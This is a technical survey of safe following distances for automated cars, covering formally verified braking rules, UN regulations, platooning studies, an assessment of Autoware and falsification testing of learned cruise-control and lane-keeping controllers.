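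The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that remains true throughout every possible run. Here the invariant is that the follower is behind the lead vehicle, that neither car is moving backwards, and that

x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

The follower must be able to stop behind the lead vehicle if both start braking now, the follower with its weakest braking and the lead vehicle with its hardest. When both are travelling at 10 m/s, this requires a gap of 6.25 metres. The controller's condition adds 7.9 metres to cover what might happen before the controller next acts.

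For example, suppose the gap is just over 14.125 metres and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerates at 2 m/s². Half a second later, the lead vehicle has covered 4 metres and slowed to 6 m/s, and the follower has covered 5.25 metres and reached 11 m/s. The gap is now just over 12.875 metres. The invariant requires more than 12.875 metres at these speeds, so it barely holds, and the follower now has to brake.

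The invariant also rules out a collision during braking. If the gap shrank to zero, the inequality would reduce to v_f²/(2b) < v_l²/(2B). Since b is no larger than B, the follower would have to be slower than the lead vehicle, so it could not have been catching up.

Loos and colleagues proved that if the follower starts safely behind the lead vehicle, it stays safely behind it forever, whatever permitted choices the two cars make. They checked this two-car proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof covers infinitely many runs, more than any number of simulations could test.

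They then extended the result to a lane with any number of cars. Each car keeps enough room to stop whatever the cars ahead do within their physical limits, so small delays do not add up along the line until a car crashes, as they do in some designs. The last step covers a highway with several lanes, where cars can enter and leave a lane. A car may enter only if it is safely behind the car ahead and safely ahead of the car behind.

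The theorem assumes that all cars brake at a rate between b and B in an emergency, that each car receives accurate information about the car ahead within time ε, and that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly. It also assumes a straight road and treats the cars as points, although adding a car length to the follower's position corrects for that. The proof is therefore about a model of driving and does not certify any particular car. The research group's web page, *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*, notes that some news reports exaggerated the results.

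### Safe distance in higher-order logic

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but it does not specify that distance in metres. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff derived it in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* using Isabelle, a theorem prover for higher-order logic. Higher-order logic is a general mathematical language whose formulas can refer to every function or every set, as well as every number.

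They take the reaction time to be zero and compare where the two cars would stop. If the follower would stop before the place where the lead vehicle began to brake, the cars do not collide. If it would stop level with the lead vehicle's final position or beyond it, they must collide. If it would stop between those two positions, they may still collide while braking.

This happens when the follower is faster and has better brakes. Suppose the lead vehicle travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and the follower travels at 14 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². Their stopping distances are 12.5 and 12.25 metres, respectively. If the initial gap is 1 metre, these distances imply that the follower stops 1.25 metres behind the lead vehicle. But the follower would close in by 2 metres during the first second, before the speeds became equal, so it hits the lead vehicle after 0.3 seconds. The correct minimum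 gap for this case is (v_r − v_f)²/(2·(b − B)), which is 2 metres here.

The RSS formula would give zero here if its reaction time were also zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that the follower's braking b is weaker than B. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found the same gap when b is larger than B, which can happen when the follower has good brakes. They added a correction for that case that includes the reaction time.

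Rizaldi and colleagues proved that their checker is sound and complete, meaning it passes a situation exactly when full braking by both cars would avoid a collision. They ran it on 3.9 million measurements of traffic on US Highway 101, and 99.74 percent passed. In the other 0.26 percent, about 10,000 measurements, the cars would have collided if both had braked fully. The checker assumes a reaction time of zero, which no human can achieve, so the pass rate overstates how safely people were driving. Rizaldi and Immler later extended the formal theory to positive reaction times in *Theory Safe_Distance_Reaction*.

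Researchers have also formalised RSS itself. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, noted that all of its proofs were manual and found a few inconsistencies in the original definitions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved with KeYmaera X, a successor to KeYmaera, that RSS prevents collisions along the lane. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff (2023), in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, corrected and generalised the original analysis in Isabelle. The braking argument has been well checked, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether its assumptions hold on a real road.

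### Unknown brakes and wet roads

A follower cannot see how hard the lead vehicle can brake. Koopman and colleagues list new tyres, upgraded brakes and the strength of the driver's leg among the factors that can make it brake harder than expected. The follower's own brakes can be worse than expected because of wear, overheating or a splash from a puddle. If the true braking values fall outside those assumed in the formula, the proof no longer applies.

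Choosing extreme values does not solve this. If B is infinite, the follower must treat every lead vehicle as if it could stop instantly, and the required gap at 30 m/s rises from 79 to 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set reasonable values, which then define what one driver may assume about another. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not prevent a crash with a car that brakes harder than the regulated value.

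Wet and icy roads reduce braking. If ice limits the follower to braking at 2 m/s² while the lead vehicle can still brake at 8 m/s², the rule gives 29.3 metres at 10 m/s. If ice limits both vehicles to 2 m/s², the rule gives 10.5 metres, less than on the dry road, because both vehicles now brake equally hard. The danger arises when the lead vehicle reaches dry road while the follower is still on the ice. Koopman and colleagues regard such changes during braking as especially difficult. Hills add to the problem, as do curves, because a tyre that is turning the car has less grip left for stopping it.

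One solution is to divide the operational design domain into many smaller ones, each with its own strict limits on factors such as friction and slope. A proof for each smaller domain can then use limits that fit its conditions, so on a flat, dry road the car does not have to leave the gap it would need on an icy hill. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right domain.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the safe distance more continuously, using a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to judge the driving conditions. The follower's braking in the RSS formula is then the friction coefficient times the acceleration due to gravity, up to the limit of the brakes. Another term adds distance when visibility is poor and is zero when visibility is perfect. The method answers the objection that RSS uses one value for all weather, but it makes the safe distance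 depend on a learned component, so the gap will be too short if the network mistakes ice for a wet road.

### Gaps that are too long

A gap of 79 metres at 30 m/s leaves room for another car. If a car 4.22 metres long pulls into the middle of it at the same speed, the follower is suddenly 37 metres behind a new lead vehicle, a headway of 1.2 seconds. No collision is imminent, but the strict rule requires the follower to brake at 4 m/s² after its reaction time. Once the gap reopens, another driver can pull in. Hard braking also forces the cars behind to react.

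Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that excessive caution is dangerous and want a car to drive without blocking traffic. Part of their answer is a separate rule against reckless cutting in, which makes the driver who cuts in responsible for leaving enough room. The model by Loos and colleagues similarly lets a car enter a lane only when the gaps are safe. But a human driver may still cut in too closely despite this responsibility, and the follower then has to cope with the short gap.

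It is more practical to reduce the distance by improving the car or what its designers know about it. Of the 79 metres needed at 30 m/s, 56 come from the difference between braking at 4 and at 8 m/s². If the follower can also guarantee 8 m/s², it needs only 19 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that regulators can allow larger values of b for robotic cars, which usually brake better than human drivers. On a real road, this stronger braking depends on brakes and tyres staying in good condition.

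*ScenePilot* (2026) attributes much of RSS's conservatism to its reaction time and its assumption of weak braking, and notes that the formula can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a collision in near misses. Crisafulli and colleagues report that their formal analysis allows a changed driving strategy that keeps smaller distances under the same safety goal, but *Slow Down, Move Over* proves that RSS is optimal along the lane. Both results can hold if the RSS distance is optimal for the original strategy and a different strategy needs less.

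A graded measure of safety also softens the rule. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025) scores each gap from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), depending on whether the follower could stop by braking comfortably or only by braking as hard as possible. With the regulatory values above and a maximum follower braking of 6 m/s², the score at 10 m/s is 0 beyond 16.9 metres and 1 below 10.7 metres. A controller using such a score could brake gently after a cut-in and brake hard only when necessary. It would need a new safety proof, because the RSS proof assumes braking of at least b.

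### Wrong measurements

The formula assumes that the values for the gap and both speeds are correct. Crisafulli and colleagues list perfect sensors and no confusion between objects among the assumptions of RSS. Relying on accurate measurements is the most serious limitation for a follower that uses a camera network. If the network overestimates the gap by 3 metres, a car at 10 m/s that needs a gap of 14.1 metres passes the check at a true gap of 12 metres, which is 2.1 metres too close.

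An error in measuring speed is just as harmful. If the lead vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the follower measures its speed as 32 m/s, the calculated distance is 7.75 metres too short. The same error has a larger effect at higher speeds because the formula squares the speed.

Random noise also weakens the proof in principle. Koopman and colleagues point out that a series of bad readings always has some probability of causing a crash, even after filtering. Many more readings reduce this probability, but a moving car has little time to take them before it must act.

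Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that RSS covers driving decisions, while engineers test perception separately on recorded data and use at least two independent systems to detect each object. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. This estimate holds only if the systems' failures are unrelated, so that two systems that each fail once in about 30,000 hours fail together about once in a billion hours. Heavy rain, however, can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

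A car can also allow for errors by checking a range of values. Rizaldi and colleagues built a checker that confirms a distance as safe only if it is safe for every value in the range. With an uncertainty of 0.125 in the recorded values, it confirmed a safe distance in 90.9 percent of the highway measurements, compared with 99.74 percent when it took the data as exact. The other situations may still have been safe, but the measurements were no longer precise enough to prove it. For this to work with a camera network, engineers need a reliable limit on the network's errors, which an average error from a test set does not provide.

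## Distances that regulations, platoons and a tested driving system use

Outside the verification literature, most rules about following distance set a minimum, which usually grows with speed as it does in the braking rule, but no maximum. The main exception is the platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control, because long gaps defeat its purpose.

### The minimum distance in UN Regulation 157

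The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. Such a system steers the car and controls its speed for long periods without input from the driver. It works on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. While the car is moving at up to 60 km/h, it must stay at least this far behind the vehicle ahead:

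| Speed (km/h) | 7.2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time gap, cars and light vans (s) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Minimum distance (m) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| Time gap, lorries and buses (s) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Minimum distance (m) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 30.6 | 40.0 |

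Each distance is the speed multiplied by the time gap, with linear interpolation for speeds between the columns. For a car, the minimum reaches 5 metres at 15.6 km/h and 15 metres at 38.9 km/h, so the regulation allows the whole 5 to 15 metre band below 15.6 km/h and none of it above 38.9 km/h. The follower in the 2023 experiment had a target speed of 40 km/h, where the regulation requires 15.6 metres, so at that speed it could not have stayed within the band and also met the regulation. For a lorry, the minimum reaches 15 metres at 30 km/h.

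RSS, with the illustrative values used earlier, gave nearly the same two speeds, 16 and 38 km/h, because the two rules have a similar form. From 10 km/h upwards, the car distances in the table equal v + 0.036·v², with v in metres per second. The first term is the distance covered in one second. The second grows with the square of the speed, as a difference in braking distances does, and would result from a follower braking at 5 m/s² behind a lead vehicle braking at 7.8 m/s². The close agreement may still be a coincidence. Korea's expert told a UN working party in 2021 that traffic rules governed the time gaps, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations.

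The regulation also requires the car to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both vehicles travel at 60 km/h, 26.7 metres apart, and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². The follower then has 44 metres in which to stop. If it reacts within half a second, it has to brake at 3.9 m/s². The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent only when braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent the crash, so on a dry road the minimum distance lets the follower stop without braking as hard as it can.

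Unlike the limits of the band, this minimum does not have to hold at every moment. If another car cuts in or the lead vehicle slows down, the system has to restore the distance "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. This avoids one drawback of the strict braking rule, under which a follower must brake at a fixed rate after every close cut-in. But the requirement is harder to test, because an engineer has to decide how many seconds the system may take to restore the distance.

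A separate rule covers the moments when the gap is too short. The system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in and holds its speed, provided that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that

time to collision > (closing speed)/12 + 0.35 seconds

Multiplying both sides by the closing speed turns the condition into one about distance. The follower closes in for 0.35 seconds before its brakes act, then brakes at 6 m/s² until the two speeds match. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3.8 metres in that time.

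Regulation 157 therefore has two lower limits, a long one for normal following and a short one within which the car must still prevent a crash. The band has only its 5-metre limit for both purposes. At 40 km/h, that limit is 10.6 metres shorter than the regulation's normal following distance.

Above 60 km/h, the system must comply with the minimum following distances of the country it is driving in. The regulation permits speeds up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves when bringing the car to a safe stop. It sets no maximum following distance at any speed. These provisions come from the March 2023 text. The UN is still amending it, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a further supplement for a vote in March 2027.

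### Systems that leave the distance to the driver

Most cars that steer and follow by themselves still need a driver who watches the road. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these driver control assistance systems, and its rule on headway is much weaker. The system has to help the driver comply with national rules. For a car, the manufacturer can meet this requirement by having the car either display the current headway setting whenever the system is active or notify the driver, when the system first becomes active on a drive, that the setting is below 2 seconds.

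Neither option changes the distance. A follower 15 metres behind at 40 km/h has a headway of 1.35 seconds, which would call for a notice at most. The regulation also requires the system to "aim to" maintain appropriate distances from other road users, wording it uses for goals that a system cannot always achieve. A test program needs a specific number to check whether a distance is "appropriate".

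The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018) supplies the definitions that the band lacks. It calls the bumper-to-bumper gap "clearance" and the time headway "time gap".

While following, the system controls the clearance according to the time gap that the driver or the car has selected. The standard also sets a minimum clearance for steady following at every speed, including standstill, because with a time gap alone the clearance would shrink to zero metres as the cars stop. The largest selectable time gap only limits the settings, so a follower does not fail for dropping further behind.

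The standard's scope is narrower than "at all times" because it does not require the system to react to stationary or slow-moving objects. An object counts as slow if its speed is below 1 m/s or 10 percent of the follower's speed, whichever is higher. For a follower travelling at 30 m/s, a car moving at 2 m/s is slow. A cruise control system can therefore conform to the standard without keeping any distance from the end of a traffic jam. ISO's draft fourth edition, which will replace the 2018 text, keeps this exclusion.

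### Why a platoon needs both limits

In a platoon, a long gap is itself a failure. Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, simulated a follower 10 metres behind a lead vehicle at 80 km/h, a headway of 0.45 seconds. At the 2 seconds mentioned in Regulation 171, the gap would be 44 metres.

One reason for such short gaps is that they let a road carry more cars. In an unbroken line of 4.5-metre cars travelling at 80 km/h, about 5,500 cars an hour pass a fixed point if the gaps are 10 metres, and about 1,600 if the gaps are 2 seconds. Another reason is lower air drag. A vehicle close behind another drives through air that the first has already set moving, so it needs less power to keep its speed. Both benefits shrink as the gap grows.

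Communication makes the short gap possible. Hager and colleagues distinguish ordinary adaptive cruise control, which relies on range sensors, from cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which the vehicles also send each other data about their motion. A range sensor can detect braking only after the lead vehicle has begun to slow down, but the lead vehicle can report it by radio as the brakes go on. If both vehicles brake equally hard from 80 km/h, a gap of 10 metres is enough as long as the following vehicle starts braking within 0.45 seconds of the lead vehicle.

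The use of radio is also a reason to limit the gaps in a platoon. Signals weaken with distance, and other vehicles can block them, so a follower that drops back may lose the messages it depends on. A larger gap also leaves room for another car to cut in. A car 4.22 metres long would have only 2.9 metres to spare at each end of a 10-metre gap, which would deter most drivers at 80 km/h, but it fits easily into 30 metres. After a cut-in, the follower's sensors measure the distance to the new car, while the radio still reports the motion of the old lead vehicle.

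Hager and colleagues studied what can happen at these distances without the radio link. Fifty people each drove six trials in a simulator on a moving platform. The link failed just as the lead vehicle began to brake at 2, 4 or 6 m/s², so the driver had to prevent a collision. In half of the trials, a display showed the distance and whether the platoon was connected.

| Braking by the lead vehicle (m/s²) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
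| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials with a collision, display on (%) | 38.8 | 44.7 | 32.7 |
| Trials with a collision, display off (%) | 20.0 | 27.1 | 18.0 |

Neither the higher collision rates with the display nor the differences between the braking levels were statistically significant. The overall rate is striking because even the mildest braking led to many collisions. When the lead vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², a follower that keeps its speed takes 3.2 seconds to close a 10-metre gap, which is long enough for an attentive driver to brake. Participants could also intervene earlier to get a gap they preferred, so some trials probably began with more than 10 metres.

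The display did help while the platoon was intact. Drivers without it intervened about 80 percent more often, and Hager and colleagues count such interventions as a loss of platoon stability. Nervousness at short distances is a likely cause. Hager and colleagues summarise an earlier simulator study in which drivers felt less comfortable at distances below about 16 metres and perceived more risk below about 7 metres.

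A fixed band suits a platoon at a steady speed better than ordinary traffic. Its lower limit still has to depend on the radio link, because 10 metres may be enough while messages arrive but is much too short once a human has to take over. A requirement for a platoon therefore needs a second, longer minimum for driving without the link, and a time limit for the follower to reach it.

### How far behind Autoware follows

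Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a complete driving system that leaves ample distance between vehicles. The open-source software is meant to drive without a human under set conditions. They ran it in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, and examined 14 driving skills, including car following.

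In each following run, the lead vehicle starts from rest with Autoware stopped behind it, accelerates to a given speed, holds that speed until the distance between the cars settles, and then brakes to a stop. Liu and colleagues chose 40 combinations of acceleration, speed and braking and ran each three times, for a total of 120 runs. On an empty road, Autoware drove at 8.3 m/s, or 30 km/h.

To choose the cases, they calculated how hard a follower would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared that deceleration with recorded human driving. They left out trivial cases, which need braking of less than 0.26 m/s², and impossible ones, which need more than the 7.06 m/s² that tyres can provide on a dry road. The remaining cases included lead vehicles that braked at 0.3 to 7 m/s².

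Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the true states of the other vehicles. The runs therefore test how it plans and controls its motion, but not how it handles errors in estimated distance.

Autoware never hit the lead vehicle in 120 runs, so it passed this skill, which requires no collision in any run. But 120 runs are too few to rule out a rare collision. A car that stayed parked would also have passed, so the pass alone shows little about how well Autoware follows.

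Liu and colleagues therefore also rate how cautiously the system drives, in five zones from aggressive to ultra-conservative. For car following they use four measures:

| Measure | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative | Autoware: range (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before starting to move (s) | below 0.3 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.8–2.0 | 2.0–3.5 | above 3.5 | 1.9–2.9 (2.0) |
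| Smallest headway while cruising (s) | below 0.5 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9–2.2 | 2.2–3.0 | above 3.0 | 5.54–9.40 (8.51) |
| Gap when it begins to brake (m) | below 2 | 2–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | above 15 | 17.3–59.6 (41.1) |
| Gap after both cars stop (m) | below 0 | 0–1 | 1–3 | 3–5 | above 5 | 7.42–7.75 (7.52) |

Some of these boundaries have outside support. The normal range for headway covers the settings of adaptive cruise control systems and the average of 1.42 seconds measured on highways. German traffic law treats a headway below 0.9 seconds as dangerous, and driving manuals recommend 3 seconds. The normal gap at standstill reflects the roughly 1.4 metres between cars in a queue and the 2 metres in the Intelligent Driver Model. The limits for the gap at the start of braking are the researchers' own judgement, so that row deserves less weight.

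If a system's measures fall into different zones, the least cautious zone determines its rating. This rule gives priority to danger, which the robustness of the band does not.

Autoware's headway, braking gap and stopping gap were ultra-conservative in all 120 runs. At 5 m/s, a headway of 8.51 seconds corresponds to a gap of 43 metres. The stopping gap hardly varied with how hard the lead vehicle braked, as expected if the software is designed to stop at a fixed distance.

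All these runs would violate the 5 to 15 metre band. The smallest gap at the start of braking was 17.3 metres, so no run could have a robustness above −2.3. Half would score −26.1 or lower, whereas a crash caused by following too closely scores no lower than −5.

Without the upper limit, the result reverses and Autoware scores well. It was still at least 7.42 metres from the lead vehicle when both had stopped, and when braking began the gap was more than the 10.8 metres that Regulation 157 requires at 30 km/h. Under a requirement that sets only a minimum distance, such a follower scores higher the further it drops back.

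These long gaps leave less room on the road for other drivers. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 5 m/s with a headway of 8.51 seconds, a lane carries about 380 cars an hour, compared with nearly 1,500 at the average human headway. Liu and colleagues mention that automated cars' headways could affect traffic flow, but do not study this effect.

A system that keeps long gaps can still drive unsafely in other situations. Autoware failed 8 of the 14 skills in the same assessment. It collided in 71 percent of runs in which an oncoming car strayed into its lane, because it never steered away. When a car in the next lane drifted towards it from ahead, Autoware avoided a collision every time, but it drew alongside the other car in 31 of 108 runs. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles over whole simulated trips, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

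The regulation and the rating zones together suggest a better band than 5 to 15 metres. Taking the lower limit from the regulation, and the upper one from the point at which following becomes ultra-conservative, a moving car would have to satisfy

max(2, v + 0.036·v²) ≤ d ≤ max(5, 3·v)

where v is the follower's speed in metres per second and d is the gap in metres. This allows 6.7 to 16.7 metres at 20 km/h, and 15.6 to 33.3 metres at 40 km/h. It is still memoryless, although a practical version would need some seconds of tolerance after a cut-in. Autoware would fail the upper limit in every run. A human driver who keeps the average highway headway of 1.42 seconds would meet both limits in ordinary following up to 42 km/h, and would be too close above that speed.

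## Searching for failures of controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues chose all of Autoware's car-following runs in advance. A falsification program instead uses the result of each run to choose the next, so it can often find a failure with fewer simulations. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) measured how well this works on learned controllers. They collected nine industrial control systems, trained neural networks to replace the original controllers, and ran the same falsification tools on both versions. The systems include an adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping assistant.

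### The two systems and their requirements

Both systems are models in Simulink, a simulation program for control engineering. The cruise control model contains a follower and a lead vehicle. Its only outside input is the lead vehicle's acceleration, and its outputs are the follower's speed and position. The follower should drive at the driver's chosen speed v_set as long as the distance d_rel to the lead vehicle exceeds a safe distance d_safe.

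The original controller in both systems uses model predictive control. In the cruise control system, it uses a linear model to predict the motion of both cars a short time ahead, picks the best acceleration for the follower, and repeats this at every time step.

Song and colleagues replaced it with networks trained by reinforcement learning. During training, a network tries commands in simulation and receives a score, called the reward, for each result. The cruise control reward penalises distances below d_safe and otherwise grows as the follower's speed approaches v_set. A network can collect a high total reward and still violate the requirement by occasionally coming too close.

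The researchers trained several networks for each system, using algorithms known as DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C, which differ in how they update the network. Each system has five requirements in STL:

| Requirement | Cruise control | Lane keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard safety | □[0,50] (d_rel ≥ d_safe) | □[0,15] (abs(e₁) ≤ 0.85) |
| Soft safety | □[0,50] (v ≤ v_set) | □[0,15] (e₁ = 0 ∧ e₂ = 0) |
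| Steady state | ◇[0,50] □[0,40] (d_rel ≥ d_safe + 0.2) | ◇[0,15] □[0,10] (abs(e₁) ≤ 0.5) |
| Resilience | □[0,50] (d_rel < d_safe + 0.2 → ◇[0,1] d_rel ≥ d_safe + 0.2) | □[0,15] (abs(e₁) > 0.5 → ◇[0,1] abs(e₁) ≤ 0.5) |
| Liveness | ◇[0,50] (v ≥ 1) | ◇[0,15] (abs(v) ≥ 1) |

Here v is the speed of the controlled car, abs means absolute value, and → means "if, then". The errors e₁ and e₂ are most likely the cross-track error and the heading error. No controller can hold both at exactly zero, so Song and colleagues used the soft requirement only to measure how far a controller strays on average and at worst.

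The liveness requirement, like the upper limit of the 5 to 15 metre band, excludes a controller that stays safe by hardly moving. But it is much weaker than the band, because a follower that reaches 1 m/s once satisfies it even if it then stops permanently. All the controllers satisfied the requirement. The falsification experiments used only hard safety, so they searched for followers that come too close but not for followers that fall behind.

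### How the search proceeds

A lead vehicle can drive in infinitely many ways, and the program needs a finite list of numbers to vary. Falsification therefore begins by parameterising the input:

1. The program chooses the lead vehicle's speed or acceleration at a few moments and fills in the values between them, for instance with straight lines.
2. It simulates both cars with this profile.
3. It computes the robustness of the run.
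4. If the robustness is negative, it stops and saves the profile as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, an optimiser uses the results so far to propose a new profile, and the program returns to the second step until it has used up its budget of simulations.

The optimisers that Song and colleagues used are forms of hill climbing. They start with random profiles and try new ones that seem likely to lower the robustness. They use only the inputs and outputs of the simulation, so they work on any controller.

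This invented example is a search for lead-vehicle behaviour that pushes the gap outside the 5 to 15 metre band. Both cars start at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 metres. The lead vehicle brakes to a lower speed and holds it, so two numbers describe its profile. The follower reacts after half a second, copies the lead vehicle's braking up to a limit of 3 m/s², and stops braking once the speeds match.

| Run (invented) | Lead vehicle's final speed (m/s) | Lead vehicle's braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Robustness (m) |
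| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | −1.7 |

Tripling the braking in run 2 lowers the robustness by only 0.3 metres. Run 3 returns to gentle braking but uses a lower final speed, and its robustness is 2 metres below that of run 1. Run 4 combines harder braking with the lower speed, and run 5 goes further in the same direction and violates the band. The optimiser found this violation without any information about the real fault, the follower's 3 m/s² limit.

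The cars do not collide in run 5, but they would if the lead vehicle braked to a standstill at 8 m/s². The search ended before trying this because it stops at the first violation, which is not necessarily the worst.

### Learned, classical and hybrid controllers compared

Song and colleagues first ran each controller on 100 random inputs. They report applying falsification only to systems that had never violated hard safety in those runs. They used two optimisers from each of two tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, and repeated every search 30 times with a budget of 300 simulations. The table gives the number of searches that found a violation.

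| Controller | Nelder–Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) | Total out of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, classical | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Lane keeping, classical | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 | 111 |
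| Lane keeping, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 117 |
| Lane keeping, A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 119 |
| Lane keeping, SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 118 |

In both systems, one learned controller had the fewest violations and another had the most. The training algorithm mattered more than whether the controller was learned or classical. The classical lane-keeping controller also failed in nearly every search.

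SOAR needed an average of 5 simulations to find a failure of the A2C lane-keeping network and 7 for the PPO network, compared with 31 for the classical controller. Oddly, 100 random runs had missed failures that the search found in an average of five. The random runs may have used a different range or shape of inputs, in which case they are weak evidence of how much the optimiser helped.

The researchers also built four hybrid cruise controllers that combine the classical controller with a learned one. The first switches between the two according to the driving situation, the second picks one at random every 0.1 seconds, the third does so every second, and the fourth averages their commands. The searches found violations in 13, 2, 5 and 6 of 120 attempts, respectively, compared with 21 for the classical controller alone.

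Song and colleagues recommend switching by situation, which did best in most of their comparisons across systems. Among these four hybrids, however, it failed most often when tested with the tools, and none of the four had fewer violations than the DDPG network alone. Song and colleagues did not build hybrids for lane keeping.

### Why standard search can miss a failure

Song and colleagues conclude that falsification "fails to handle several AI-enabled CPS" (cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control). For cruise control and lane keeping, this holds for only some learned controllers. The falsification tools rarely found failures in the two DDPG networks, but they found failures in the other lane-keeping networks almost every time.

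When few searches find a violation, the controller may be safe or the search method may be poor. The two S-TaLiRo optimisers found no violations by the TD3 cruise control network in 60 searches totalling 18,000 simulations, but the network is unsafe, because Nelder–Mead found violations in 25 of 30 searches. Results were similar for the PPO and A2C fuel-control networks in the same benchmark, where Nelder–Mead found violations in every search and the S-TaLiRo optimisers found none.

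A likely reason is that hill climbing works well when a slightly more demanding profile produces a slightly smaller margin, as in the invented search, because the shrinking margin guides the search towards the failure. But a trained network can handle almost all profiles well and respond badly to a narrow group of them, so the robustness stays high until the search happens to hit that group. Song and colleagues likewise blame the networks' unusual decision logic and suggest that search tools should use the network's structure, though they did not test this explanation.

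The parameterisation can also cause a search to miss failures. If a program sets the lead vehicle's speed at seven evenly spaced moments in 50 seconds, those moments are more than 8 seconds apart, so the program cannot try a profile in which the lead vehicle brakes sharply for only one second.

### What later methods changed

One response is to guide the search with the network's internal behaviour. *FalsifAI*, which the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents as the first method of this kind, runs two loops. The outer loop keeps a queue of inputs and prioritises those that increase coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised over time. The inner loop searches near a promising input for one with lower robustness. When robustness gives no direction, the program can still make progress by exercising parts of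 the network that earlier runs had not.

Another response is to choose the input during the simulation. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do this. At each step, the network receives the state of the system, picks the next input, and earns a reward of e^(−robustness) − 1, which grows as the system gets closer to violating a requirement. On a speed limit requirement for a simulated car, one version of the method found a violation in all 20 searches, while simulated annealing and another standard optimiser found none. On two requirements about gear changes, the same version succeeded in at most 10 percent of searches, because it tended to choose extreme inputs.

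In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) treat the search as planning a route to a violation for a system that includes both the car and its surroundings. They report better results than with alternative methods on a car with a neural controller, although its task was to avoid obstacles, not to follow another car.

The most recent change lets a language model propose the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give OpenAI's gpt-5-mini the STL formula and the names of the inputs and outputs. After each run, the prompt also includes the robustness, a few output values and the moment that determined the robustness. For a following car that came too close, this would be the moment of closest approach. The model then suggests one new input. It can infer from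 the name "throttle" that increasing this input will raise the speed, which a numerical optimiser can find only by trying different inputs.

The method was compared with the best results from 2025 on the benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. On three requirements from a car-following benchmark called Chasing Cars, it found a violation in all 10 searches, after an average of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.7 simulations. The best competition tool, FReaK, needed 3.6, 3.0 and 5.7. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system and uses it to calculate which input should give the lowest robustness.

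These three requirements were not hard to break, since random inputs also violated them in every search, after 10 to 78 simulations on average. On a fourth requirement, FReaK found a violation in every search but needed 177 simulations, while the language model found one in 5 of 10 searches with a limit of 100 simulations.

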